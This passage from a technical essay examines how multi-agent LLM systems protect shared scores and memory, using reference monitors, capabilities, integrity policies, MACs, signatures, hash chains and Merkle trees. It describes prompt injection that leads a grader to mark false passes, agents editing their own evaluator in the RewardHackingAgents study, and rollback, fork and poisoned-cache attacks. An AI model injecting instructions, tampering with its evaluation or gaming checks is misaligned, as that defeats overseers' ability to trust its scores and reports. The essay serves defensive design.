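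The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose tasks that were likely to be affected, so error rates in everyday use may be much lower than these. The kind of error is more worrying than the rate, because in one of the hospital datasets 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, with nothing to alert the user.

No lock or version number would have helped, because each convention entered the memory properly and nobody overwrote it. Yang and colleagues tried having a language model strip personal conventions from each interaction before saving it. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% in the hospital datasets, where the memory also held program code from earlier answers. The filter removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the line of code that rounded them. They suggest labelling each entry with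 the user, task and scope it belongs to, and checking it again before using it for someone else.

Agents can also lose information when they pass it to each other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical contradictions in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, such as two different revenue figures for one company. They compared a single agent with a team whose lead could not read the documents and had to send workers to read separate parts. Three models did each task twice under each arrangement, at similar cost.

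Teams retrieved both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, against 50.2% for single agents, but flagged the conflict in only 13.2%, against 16.2%. Most of the loss of evidence happened when workers reported back. Of the pairs of figures that the workers had collectively read, only 35.2% appeared in full in their reports. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to find it suspicious and may leave it out. Teams detected 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, compared with 22.5% for single agents on the same conflicts. When different workers had read the two figures, teams detected 10.0% and single agents 18.9%.

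The overall fall of three percentage points is small for a study with 11 tasks. Detection dropped by 5.5 points for each of the two GPT models but rose by 2.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The loss between workers and lead is much larger and easier to explain. Leads that could choose whether to delegate, and could read the documents themselves, did best, detecting 24.2% of conflicts. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend overlapping access to documents instead of strict partitions.

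*Lost in Delegation* (2026) found a similar gap in web research. When a website blocked a page visit, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate and 52% for teams that could choose whether to delegate. In the teams, the agent writing the answer received only its helper's final response, so it might never learn that a page had been blocked. The affected questions may have differed between the groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

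### A valid write of the wrong number

These accidents are a good reason to coordinate agents, but they don't show that coordination is enough. Suppose Worker's code can call `set_score`, and the score is 0.57 at version 5. Worker reads the current record and submits 0.91 with version 5. The versions match, so the function accepts the score and moves the version to 6. Checking the version number shows whether a writer has seen the latest value, but not whether the writer had any right to change it.

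The other methods have the same gap. Worker can take the lock, write 0.91 and release it correctly, or it can send +0.34 to a reducer that adds. LangGraph also has an `Overwrite` wrapper, which LangChain documents as a way to write a value directly, "bypassing any reducer". Two overwrites of the same key in one step raise an error, but a single overwrite takes effect. A single-writer rule would forbid Worker's change, but if the rule exists only in the agents' instructions, Worker can break it. The system that Lyu and colleagues built could help spread a false score by promptly notifying Router that the number had changed. They state that their guarantee assumes agents follow the protocol.

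Defenders of coordination can fairly reply that a valid overwrite does harm only if some agent would make one that it shouldn't. If Worker never would, forbidding such overwrites adds passwords and points of failure but prevents no harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do alter values they should leave alone.

But the argument from a common owner only addresses what the agents have been told to want. An agent that reads a malicious web page may write 0.91 without wanting anything for itself, and Cursor's agents skipped the lock with no attacker involved. So even a friendly team benefits from making `set_score` the only way to change a score. Once every write passes through that function, refusing Worker's calls takes little extra work, provided that the surrounding program identifies the caller and Worker's code cannot reach the dictionary by another route.

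## The view that agents should not be able to reach the value

Some designers would start with those two conditions. Once both hold, Worker's attempt to write 0.91 fails whether Worker is honest, careless or influenced by a web page.

The idea is half a century old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on computers to be shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom would run their own programs. Security at the time mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine, which did not stop legitimate users from deliberately misusing it. Anderson's panel complained that the designers of commercial systems had built controls on the assumption of a "benign environment", in which any violation would be an accident. Locks and version numbers rest on much the same assumption.

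### A guard on every access

The panel recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each party that acts and a column for each thing it might use. A table for the three agents could look like this:

| | Submitted work | Reviews | Scores |
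|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | add | | |
| Grader | read | add | |
| Router | | | read |

The monitor refuses anything in an empty cell, and no agent has permission to write a score.

Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: nobody can tamper with it, no program can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the third, nobody can know whether the first two hold. Staged attacks can't show that they hold, because a failed attempt proves only that one team found no way in. As far as the panel knew, every team that had tried to break into a system had succeeded.

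The HIS 635, a commercial system of the day, failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so programs could get around the check. GCOS III could not serve as the guard either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine and attackers had already broken into it several times. Stinner's sandbox failed for a similar reason forty years later, because its barrier was the whole core of Python.

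The panel saw little hope of adding security to a finished system. It made a partial exception for a machine whose users could only submit database queries and could not run their own programs. The database software could then check each query. An agent that acts only through tools is in roughly the same position as those users, while one that executes code in the shared process is more like the Air Force's programmers.

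### A service without a "set score" command

A small service can play the guard's part for the team. It runs in its own process, outside the agents' memory, and handles one request at a time:

```python
totals = {"worker": [31, 50]}            # checks passed, checks made
open_jobs = {"job-17": ("worker", 5)}    # who did it, checks due

def submit_review(caller, job, results):
    agent, due = open_jobs[job]
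    if caller != "grader" or caller == agent:
        raise PermissionError
    if len(results) != due or any(type(r) is not bool for r in results):
        raise ValueError
    del open_jobs[job]
    totals[agent][0] += sum(results)
    totals[agent][1] += due

def read_score(caller, agent):
    if caller != "router":
        raise PermissionError
    passed, made = totals[agent]
    return passed / made
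```

Worker has passed 31 of its 50 checks so far, so Router reads 0.62. Grader can report whether Worker passed each of the five checks on job 17, but it can't send a score because no function accepts one. The surrounding program sets `caller` based on the connection a request arrives on.

Anderson's table lists who may do what, but it doesn't rule out a function that lets Grader write any number. David Clark and David Wilson made the case against such functions in 1987, when they compared commercial and military security policies. They started from accounting, where even an authorised clerk may not just type in a new balance. In their model, users can change protected data only by running certified procedures, which a person has examined and found to always take the data from one valid state to another. The computer enforces a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.

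Most lines of `submit_review` correspond to one of Clark and Wilson's rules. They required a procedure that takes unchecked input to either convert any such input safely or reject it. The test for true-or-false values stops Grader from sending the number 1,000 as the result of one check. Deleting the job stops Grader from submitting the same good review twice. Clark and Wilson's rules would also require the service to write each review to a log that it can only add to, and a separate procedure to confirm that the data are in a valid state. Here, that procedure could recount the totals from the log.

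They also wanted to separate duties, the principle that kept the National Research Council's purchasing clerks from carrying out a fraud alone. Here, the condition `caller == agent` applies that principle. It has no effect while Grader only reviews, but if Grader ever takes on a job, it can't review that job. Such a rule depends on who did what earlier, so a fixed table of permissions can't express it. Nash and Poland, two security consultants, described a rule of this kind from commercial practice and argued that mechanisms built to the US government's security criteria could not implement it on their own. They also found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy yet failed to meet Clark and Wilson's rules. Those rules are therefore more useful as a checklist for the score service than as a test of whether it is sound.

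Cheating is slower when agents cannot set a score directly. Grader would have to report 162 passes in a row to raise Worker's score from 0.62 to 0.91. But it would need only 14 to reach Router's threshold of 0.70, so a Grader that lies can still get Worker hired, even though the service would count every reported pass correctly.

### The confused deputy

Grader may also be tricked into reporting false passes. Worker's submission is text, so it could include an instruction for any reviewer to mark all five checks as passed. If Grader obeys, the service receives a proper request from the right agent. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem, and the original incident is a good guide to how much a designer can do about it.

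In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to save statistics about its own use, so it gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote it.

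The compiler became dangerous when it received its extra permission, even though no line of its code was faulty. None of the obvious repairs worked well. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to write there. If it refused the billing file by name, somebody would have to update it for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and its customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, he counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in it.

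He argued that the trouble came from separating a file's name from the permission to use it. The customer supplied a name, and the system combined it with the compiler's permission, which applied to any file in the directory. A capability keeps the reference and the permission together. It is an unforgeable reference that permits any program holding it to use the thing it refers to. The compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have had to pass the compiler another. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one.

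The score service can work the same way. It issues Grader a separate reference for each job that is ready for review, instead of one `submit_review` that takes the name of a job. The reference for job 17 can only record five results for that job. If Worker's text persuades Grader to pass everything, the total becomes 36 out of 55, or 0.65, and Router still refuses. The text can't redirect Grader to another job, since Grader has no way to name one. But three such reviews would raise Worker's score to 0.71, because capabilities limit the damage a misled agent can do but can't make it judge correctly.

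Capabilities also remove the need for `caller`. Unix-like operating systems already have something close to a capability in the file descriptor, a number that a process uses to refer to a file or connection it has open. According to the University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a process can't gain access to something new by guessing such a number. It must inherit the descriptor when it starts or receive it from another process. A launcher could therefore give Grader a connection that accepts only reviews and Router a connection that answers only requests for scores, and give Worker neither. This doesn't work between objects inside one Python process, because introspection lets code find references that nobody gave it.

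Hardy, then an employee of a company that built a capability-based system, reported that such systems usually turned out smaller than those based on lists of permissions. Most agent frameworks instead give an agent broad standing permissions. *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, tested eight common agent designs, all running on the same language model, against 14 kinds of attack. On average, the designs failed 54% of the time against attempts to confuse them about who had authority, the second-highest rate of the 14. In 27% of all failures, an agent had treated text from a source without authority as an instruction, or had acted under the wrong identity.

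The 54% average is somewhat doubtful. Puppala and colleagues list the designs that broke in at least 30% of runs under standard settings, and for this attack they list only one of the eight. That is hard to reconcile with a 54% average unless the average includes runs with looser settings.

### Keeping low-trust data out of high-trust places

Capabilities control what Grader can do after it reads Worker's text. One could also control the reading. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Kenneth Biba, gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level and restricts the flow of information between levels. Write il(x) for the level of x. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

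- A program s may read data o only if il(s) ≤ il(o). It may not read down.
- A program s may write data o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). It may not write up.
- A program s may call another program t only if il(t) ≤ il(s).

Together, the first two rules prevent information from flowing to data with a higher level. Suppose a program s reads data o₁ and writes data o₂. The first rule gives il(s) ≤ il(o₁) and the second gives il(o₂) ≤ il(s), so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). The same holds at every later step, however many programs pass the information along. If the web page that Worker reads has a lower level than the scores, nothing on the page can influence a score, even through a chain of ten honest agents.

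The policy handles Worker well, because at a low level Worker can't write scores or call the service. But no level allows Grader to grade. At a high level, Grader may call the service but may not read Worker's submission, which is low, while at a low level it may read the submission but not call the service.

Biba saw that the strict policy would put many objects out of a program's reach, and he described two looser ones. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the lowest data it has read. Grader would start at a high level, drop when it opened the submission, and could then no longer report what it found. Biba called this "rather disagreeable", since a program could disable itself by accident and would have to restart to recover. His ring policy also lets a program read anything, but bans it from writing to data above its own level.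 Grader could work under this policy, but it would have to check for itself that what it reads doesn't corrupt what it writes. Biba therefore wanted someone to verify the program, which nobody can yet do for a language model in the sense he meant.

Clark and Wilson's certified procedures offer a solution, because they are allowed to turn untrusted input into trusted data by one fixed, inspected route. In the score service, only five true-or-false values pass along this route. Worker's text can influence those values through Grader, but the text itself never reaches Router, so Router can't follow any instructions in it.

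### PerMIT and the confirmation gate

Language-model systems that label their data strictly run into Biba's difficulty. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, isolates the planning model from untrusted text, attaches capability-based policies to data and asks the user to confirm some actions. In the AgentDyn benchmark, whose tasks change as the agent works, the CaMeL set-ups scored zero for usefulness. The test was automated, so presumably no user was there to confirm actions.

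*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and proposes a design for agents' long-term memory that lets untrusted data through after explicit approval. PerMIT trusts only values that the user typed or that someone has confirmed at a gate. The surrounding program stores everything from tools, web pages and files in blocks that never change, and labels each block with its source.

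Two language models divide the work. A quarantined reader can look through the untrusted memory but has no tools. The protected agent makes the plans and has the tools, but it can't read untrusted text. When it requests untrusted content from memory, it receives an opaque handle, a token that stands for the content without revealing it, which it can pass along. The memory interface has seven operations, which write an entry, recall one, search the untrusted region, summarise content in a fixed format, display it, confirm it and evict it. A summary of untrusted text stays untrusted.

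Suppose Worker's web page lists Worker's score as 0.91, and the protected agent tries to pass the handle for that number to a tool that sets scores. The gate stops the call and displays the exact value, its source and the user's original request. A person, a language model or both then accept or reject the call. Jiang and colleagues chose this arrangement so that every attack they consider must pass through a single recorded decision.

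They prove two theorems about it. According to the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one that the user typed or one that somebody confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second concerns influence. Take two runs with the same user input, the same random choices and the same timing, but with completely different untrusted content in memory. If DT is the full record of what the gate displayed and what was decided there, and Beh is everything the protected agent did, then:

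DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⇒ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

Hidden text can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing what the gate displays. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the core of both theorems for the single-user case.

The proofs assume that the labels are right, that stored blocks never change and that the display shows what is really there. A program that lets Worker's code into its own process would break all three assumptions. The theorems also assume that every acceptance is correct. Jiang and colleagues state that a trusted value is one with an approved origin, which does not guarantee that it is true.

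A narrower gap affects scores, because the user confirms each value for a tool separately, not the combination of values in a call. If the user confirms "0.91" for the score tool because another agent earned it, and confirms "worker" on another occasion, the agent may later combine them to give Worker 0.91 without triggering the gate. The theorem still holds, because the user confirmed each value. A developer could close this gap by making the tool take the agent and score as one combined value, or by leaving out the tool, as in the score service.

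No attack in Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory, succeeded when the agent itself or a small language model ran the gate. This is encouraging for teams that work without a person present. But the result covers only the attacks in that benchmark, and untrusted text can also mislead a model that reads it at the gate.

Constant confirmation is tiring, so PerMIT shares the work among users. When enough different users have confirmed an entry for a tool, later users may use it without confirming it themselves. If a user rejects an entry, PerMIT freezes its promotion and sends it to a panel of later users, so that one hostile user can't delete good entries. In a trial with up to 90 agents and no people, none of the planted instructions tested gained this shared approval, and new agents with access to the resulting knowledge did better on customer-service tasks for a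 telecoms company. The bound on the risk depends on how many identities an attacker can obtain, which is hard to limit where creating an agent costs almost nothing.

### An experiment with the evaluator inside and outside reach

PerMIT guards against misleading text, whereas *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that could edit the program that scored them. Each agent had to improve a machine-learning model by proposing changes to files in a folder, which held the training program, the data and the evaluation program that measured the model's accuracy. An agent could inflate its score by altering the evaluation program or by making the training program read the test answers, which were supposed to stay unseen.

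Atinafu and Cohen used three tasks: judging credit risk from tables of figures, recognising objects in small photographs, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They ran them under four sets of permissions. The first set had no restrictions. The second calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluation program stored outside the folder, so edits to the local copy had no effect. The third blocked the training program from reading test data, and the fourth combined both protections.

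They first ran scripted attacks that always tried both methods, 120 times under each set of permissions for each of two language models. They then ran two types of "natural" agent, which had instructions to improve the result and no suggestion to cheat, for a total of 240 runs per set and model. The results were the same for both models:

| Permissions | Scripted attack alters the score | Scripted attack uses test answers | Natural agents compromise the result |
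|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluation outside | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, an agent that changed nothing went through 960 runs without a single false accusation.

The zeros in the second column are expected, because a score calculated elsewhere can't depend on edits to the local file, but they do confirm that the design works as intended. The third column is more instructive for anyone building a score service. Even with evaluation outside the agent's reach, the scripted attack cheated every time by reading the answers. Worker could likewise earn a high score without changing any of Grader's checks if it could read them before doing the job.

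Natural agents never tried to read the test data, but they edited the evaluation program in half of their runs. Atinafu and Cohen count any change to that program as an attempt, so the figure includes clumsy rewrites as well as deliberate cheating. But when the edits took effect, the reported results tended to be higher than the true ones.

The 50% rate is odd because it is the same for two models of very different size, and the two types of natural agent contributed equal numbers of runs. If every run were an independent coin toss, exactly 120 edits in 240 runs would happen about 5% of the time, and about 0.3% of the time for both models at once. A more likely explanation is that one type of agent always edited the evaluation program and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen report a combined rate for the two types, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, and rounding could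 also have hidden small differences. If this explanation is right, the 50% mostly reflects the researchers' decision to test one agent of each type, and is weak evidence of how often agents in general would tamper.

Both models are also small and old. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and Qwen1.5 has 7 billion, far fewer than the models that run most agents in use. A stronger model might leave the evaluation program alone because it understands the task better, or it might get around the protections in ways these two did not find. The experiment excluded escapes through the operating system, and its file monitoring could miss files read by a separate process that the training program started.

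Moving evaluation outside increased the median running time by 25% to 31% for natural agents. For the agent that changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to natural agents triggering more rounds of evaluation, each with its own trusted check. The score service does far less work because it adds up a few true-or-false values and doesn't rerun a trained model.

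### When the guard becomes the target

Once the agents can't reach the score, anyone who wants to change it has to attack the service. One successful attack then changes every score, and if the service stops, Router can't read any. Anderson accepted this concentration because a single small component is easier to examine than a whole system. The service above has about twenty lines, which a reviewer can read quickly. But it also relies on Python, the operating system and whatever program starts the agents and assigns their connections, so reading those lines checks only part of what protects the scores.

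Anderson's reference monitor relies on conditions outside its control, which an attacker could target instead. Something else must correctly identify each user, nobody must be able to interfere with messages on their way to the monitor, and the hardware must work. In the team's case, an attacker doesn't need a flaw in the service if they can obtain Grader's connection or alter messages between the service and Router. By altering messages, they could make Router read 0.91 while the service still holds 0.62. Encrypted connections and cryptographic tags on the data address this second attack.

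For a machine that only answered database queries, the panel thought the main risk was that someone who wrote or maintained its software would leave a hidden way in. In a team of agents, the maintainer may itself be an agent. If the team's owner asks Worker to fix a bug in the service, Worker can change `read_score` so that it returns 0.91, and the next version will run with the guard's full authority. Worker is then in the same position as the agents that Atinafu and Cohen allowed to edit the program that evaluated them. Clark and Wilson barred people who certify a procedure from running it. The owner can apply the same rule by keeping the service's code where no agent can write to it, but a person must then approve every fix.

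## The view that every change should be detectable

If an attacker gets past the score service, or alters its messages on the way to Router, Router can't tell the altered score from a real one. Some designers would therefore attach a proof to the score itself, so that Router can check that Grader wrote it, no matter which machines have stored or carried it. Crosby and Wallach argue for this in the case of event logs. They think a system should guarantee to detect when insiders with high-level access rewrite the log, even though preventing this "might be impossible".

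### From a hash to a secret key

The obvious proof is a fingerprint made with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Grader could store the hash of 0.62 beside the score, and Router could recompute it and compare. This catches a disk error or a garbled message, but not a change by Worker, who can write 0.91 and then store the hash of 0.91, because anyone can compute SHA-256 without a secret. A plain hash protects the score only if Router receives the hash through a channel that Worker can't alter.

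A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key to the calculation. Grader and Router share the key, Grader stores the resulting tag beside the score, and Router recomputes the tag before using the score. The most common kind of MAC, HMAC, hashes twice:

HMAC(k, m) = H(k₁ ‖ H(k₂ ‖ m))

Here m is the message, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and k₁ and k₂ are two strings derived from the key k. With a single SHA-256 hash, H(k ‖ m), anyone who sees the hash can calculate the hash for a longer message that begins with m, without knowing k. The outer hash prevents this.

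Grader also has to decide what to tag. If it tags only the number 0.62, the tag is valid wherever that number appears. This function tags five fields together:

```python
import hashlib, hmac, json

def tag(key, entry):
    names = ("run", "subject", "writer", "value", "seq")
    message = json.dumps([entry[n] for n in names]).encode()
    return hmac.new(key, message, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()

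entry = {"run": "run-8", "subject": "worker", "writer": "grader",
         "value": 0.62, "seq": 3}
entry["tag"] = tag(grader_key, entry)
```

The function puts the fields in a list instead of running them together, because "job1" followed by "2a" would otherwise give the same text as "job12" followed by "a". Each field blocks a different attack:

| Field | If the tag left it out, Worker could |
|---|---|
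| value | replace 0.62 with 0.91 |
| subject | copy another agent's 0.91 to its own entry |
| run | bring over a 0.91 that it earned on an easier project |
| writer | pass off a generous mark from Auditor as Grader's, if both use one key |
| seq | give an old score the number of the latest one |

Sequence numbers expose a rollback, in which an old entry replaces a newer one, only if the reader knows the latest number. Suppose Grader has given Worker scores of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.62, in entries numbered 1 to 3. Worker saves a copy of entry 2 and later puts it back in place of entry 3. The tag on entry 2 is genuine, and its score of 0.71 is high enough for Router to delegate. Router can reject the entry only if it knows that Grader has reached number 3. If Router remembers the highest number it has seen, it will catch many rollbacks, but if it has just restarted or hasn't looked since entry 2,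 it will accept the old score.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) applies the same method to key-value caches, the internal numbers that a language model computes from text it has read. Specialist models read separate pieces of evidence and send their caches to a coordinator, about 279 MB per question on the main benchmark. People can't read a cache, so a specialist's short written summary can look plausible even after someone has replaced the cache. The HMAC covers the specialist's identity, the session, the model, a hash of the summary, a description of the cache's format and a hash of its contents. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 tampered ones.

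A correct HMAC should produce this result, so the test mostly shows that the code worked as intended. The replay also compared only recorded identities and metadata, because the earlier attack runs had saved descriptions of the caches but not their full contents. In separate self-tests on actual cache data, the HMAC check did reject a change to a single value, a wrong session and a wrong key.

The tag protects a cache only after an honest specialist has produced it, so a compromised specialist can compute a harmful cache and tag it correctly. In one such attack, Brito and Baquero tuned a cache to mislead the coordinator while keeping its numbers at a normal size. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.3% to 7.7%, and a filter that looked for unusually large numbers rejected none of the 65 malicious caches. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that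 depends on a secret key, to the numbers in the cache. The watermark can expose an agent that discards what earlier agents sent it, but it is less clear what it could reveal about an agent that uses that input and still lies.

### Who made the tag?

Router needs the key to check a tag, and it can use the same key to make one. If an investigator finds a score of 0.91 with a valid tag, they know that Grader or Router made it, but can't tell which. If ten agents share the key, the tag proves only that one of the ten wrote the score, and the `writer` field holds whatever name that agent chose. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a tool for checking saved machine-learning models before a program loads them, acknowledges that any holder of its HMAC secret can generate new valid evidence.

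A separate key for each pair of agents helps a little. If only Grader and Router share a key, Router can attribute any valid tag it didn't make itself to Grader. But Router can't prove this to Auditor, because Router could have made the tag.

A digital signature solves this by using two keys. Grader signs each entry with a private key that it gives to nobody. Everyone else, including Router, Auditor and the team's owner, has the matching public key, which lets them check Grader's signature on a score but not forge it. Grader can't easily deny signing a score unless it claims that someone stole its private key.

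Signatures take more computing time than MACs. Crosby and Wallach measured 1,750 entries a second on one processor core with signing, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. A team of agents is unlikely to need even the lower rate. Distributing the public keys needs more care. If Worker can replace Grader's public key in Router's settings with its own, Router will accept Worker's signatures as Grader's.

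### A chain of scores

A signature on one entry shows nothing about the entries before it. A hash chain ties them together by including each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next. Real chains use SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy fingerprint works the same way. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add 13 times the score in hundredths, and keep the last three digits:

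| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 7 × 0 + 13 × 74 = 962 | 962 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7 × 962 + 13 × 71 = 7657 | 657 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 7 × 657 + 13 × 62 = 5405 | 405 |

Suppose Worker changes the second score to 0.91. The fingerprint of that entry should now be 917, so the stored 657 reveals the change. If Worker stores 917 instead, the third entry's fingerprint should be 225, but the chain still holds 405. Worker can change that too, but then the chain ends in 225, and anyone who noted the old ending knows that somebody has rewritten the history. The last fingerprint, called the head, can therefore be used to check every entry before it. With only a thousand possible fingerprints, Worker could search for false scores that happen to end in 405, but with SHA-256 that search would take too long to be practical.

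A simpler attack, in which Worker deletes the third entry, works much better. The remaining chain is valid, ends in 657 and gives Worker a score of 0.71, and every entry can have Grader's genuine signature. Nothing in the chain shows that it was once longer, so Router would have to know from another source that the head had reached 405.

Researchers met this problem long before language models, in work on mobile agents, which are programs that travel from one computer to another. *Protecting the Computation Results of Free-Roaming Agents* (Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü, 1998) considers a program that visits a series of shops to collect price offers. Each shop runs the program, so it can read and change the offers already collected, and it has a reason to delete cheaper ones. In one of the paper's protocols, each shop signs its offer together with a hash of the previous entry and the name of the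 next shop. A later shop can't alter an earlier offer without invalidating a signature. It also can't cut the list short and add its own offer at the end, because the last remaining shop has named a different successor.

Two dishonest shops working together can still remove every offer collected between them. The earlier shop signs its offer again and names its partner as the next stop. A team of agents that passes a plan from one member to the next has the same weakness if two members cooperate.

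### Merkle trees and auditors

Checking a chain takes longer as it grows. An auditor who noted the head after entry 3 has to work through every later entry to confirm that today's head continues the same history. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The keeper of the record hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄:

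root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the keeper sends the entry itself, along with h₄ and the combined hash of the first two entries. The reader rebuilds the root from these and compares it with the published one. Each doubling of the record adds only one hash to the proof. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3 KB to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

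Their design assumes that the keeper is dishonest. Every time the keeper adds an entry, it must sign and publish the new root, which commits it to the whole record at that moment. It could still publish the root of one history today and of an unrelated one tomorrow, so an auditor also demands proof that the later record contains the earlier one unchanged.

Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log held three entries, and the log now holds seven. The keeper sends five hashes: one for the first two entries together, one each for the third and fourth, one for the fifth and sixth together, and one for the seventh. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two, treating the later places in the tree as empty, and rebuilds the new root from all five. If both match the published roots, the first three entries haven't changed. The auditor learns this without reading the entries, and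 can then discard the old root.

Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree for public logs of the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. The method depends on people or programs to audit the log. If a keeper knows that nobody will check a new entry, it can change that entry freely. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they require whoever adds an entry to send the new root to the auditors immediately. Otherwise, whoever added the entry could later help the keeper remove it.

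### Two readers, two histories

A keeper can also create a fork by showing different records to different readers. For example, it might show Auditor all three of Worker's scores but show Router only the first two. Both records are valid, so neither reader can find anything wrong alone. Comparing roots reveals the fork. Readers can pass their roots to one another, or the root can be published where everyone sees the same one. Outside witnesses can also compare roots, without keeping a copy of the scores or agreeing on what the scores should be.

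SUNDR, a network file system that Li, Krohn and colleagues described in 2004, makes a fork hard to hide once it has happened. Its users trust one another but not the server that stores their files. With every operation, a user signs a list of how many operations they have seen from each user. If the server is honest, no count in a new list is lower than in the list before it.

Suppose the server hides Grader's third score from Router. Grader has signed (3, 0), meaning three operations by Grader and none by Router. Router sees two scores, delegates a task to Worker and signs (2, 1). Each list is higher than the other in one position, so neither can have followed the other. Anyone who sees both lists knows that the server forked the history. The server must therefore hide all of Grader's later operations from Router, and all of Router's from Grader, because seeing any of them would expose the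 fork. This property is called fork consistency.

A team can use this by having a separate program write the time into the store every few seconds. If Grader and Router both keep seeing new times, a fork between them can be only seconds old. If either stops seeing new times, it has been cut off from that program. Even a delay of a few seconds matters, because Router may already have given Worker the job by the time the fork is detected.

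### How little a reader has to remember

Both rollbacks and forks succeed because the reader remembers too little. In 1991, Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor studied how much it has to remember. In their model, all reads and writes to a large untrusted store pass through a checker that has a small trusted memory. An offline checker lets the team work, then reports whether the store ever returned a wrong value. An online checker has to catch each wrong value before anyone uses it.

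The offline checker attaches the current time to everything it writes. Before it overwrites a value, it reads the old one. After a read, it writes the same value back with a new time. It keeps two collections, R for everything the store has returned and W for everything the checker has written. In this example, the store holds scores for Worker and for another agent, Helper, and cheats at time 4 by returning Worker's old score:

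| Time | Operation | Added to R | Added to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create Worker's score | | Worker 0.71, time 1 |
| 2 | Create Helper's score | | Helper 0.80, time 2 |
| 3 | Grader lowers Worker's score | Worker 0.71, time 1 | Worker 0.62, time 3 |
| 4 | Router reads Worker's score | Worker 0.71, time 1 | Worker 0.71, time 4 |
| End | Checker reads everything | Worker 0.71, time 4; Helper 0.80, time 2 | |

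If the store had returned the correct entries, R and W would now be identical, since the checker would have read back each entry it wrote exactly once. Here R contains the score from time 1 twice and lacks the 0.62 from time 3. The store can't repair this later, because every entry in W has its own time, so returning one entry twice always leaves another that the checker never reads back. The checker also rejects any value whose time isn't in the past, so the store can't make R and W match by returning an entry before the checker writes it.

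R and W would grow as large as the history, but the checker needs only a short fingerprint of each. For example, it can use a secret key to turn every entry into a large, random-looking number and keep one running total for R and one for W. The method adds one extra read or write per operation, plus the final pass. But the checker detects the false 0.71 only at the end, after Router has used it.

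An online checker costs more. It can keep the root of a Merkle tree in its trusted memory, so that every read comes with a proof and every write updates the hashes between the entry and the root. For a million scores, that means about 20 levels of hashes. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that no design can do much better. If the store holds n bits, the checker can remember p bits, and each operation needs q accesses to the store, then:

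p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

O(q) means at most a constant multiple of q. Suppose the trusted memory is much smaller than the store, with p no larger than n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. The inequality then requires (log n)^O(q) to be at least n^ε. Taking logarithms shows that q must grow at least as fast as log n / log log n, a rate the best known designs achieve. The result covers checkers that rely on cryptography, so a better hash function won't lower this bound.

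The bound hardly matters for a handful of scores, because Router's own process can remember all the latest sequence numbers. It matters more for a shared memory with millions of entries, and for computer hardware. *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking* (Suh, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) proposes processors that check external memory using a very small amount of trusted storage on the chip.

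### What current systems sign

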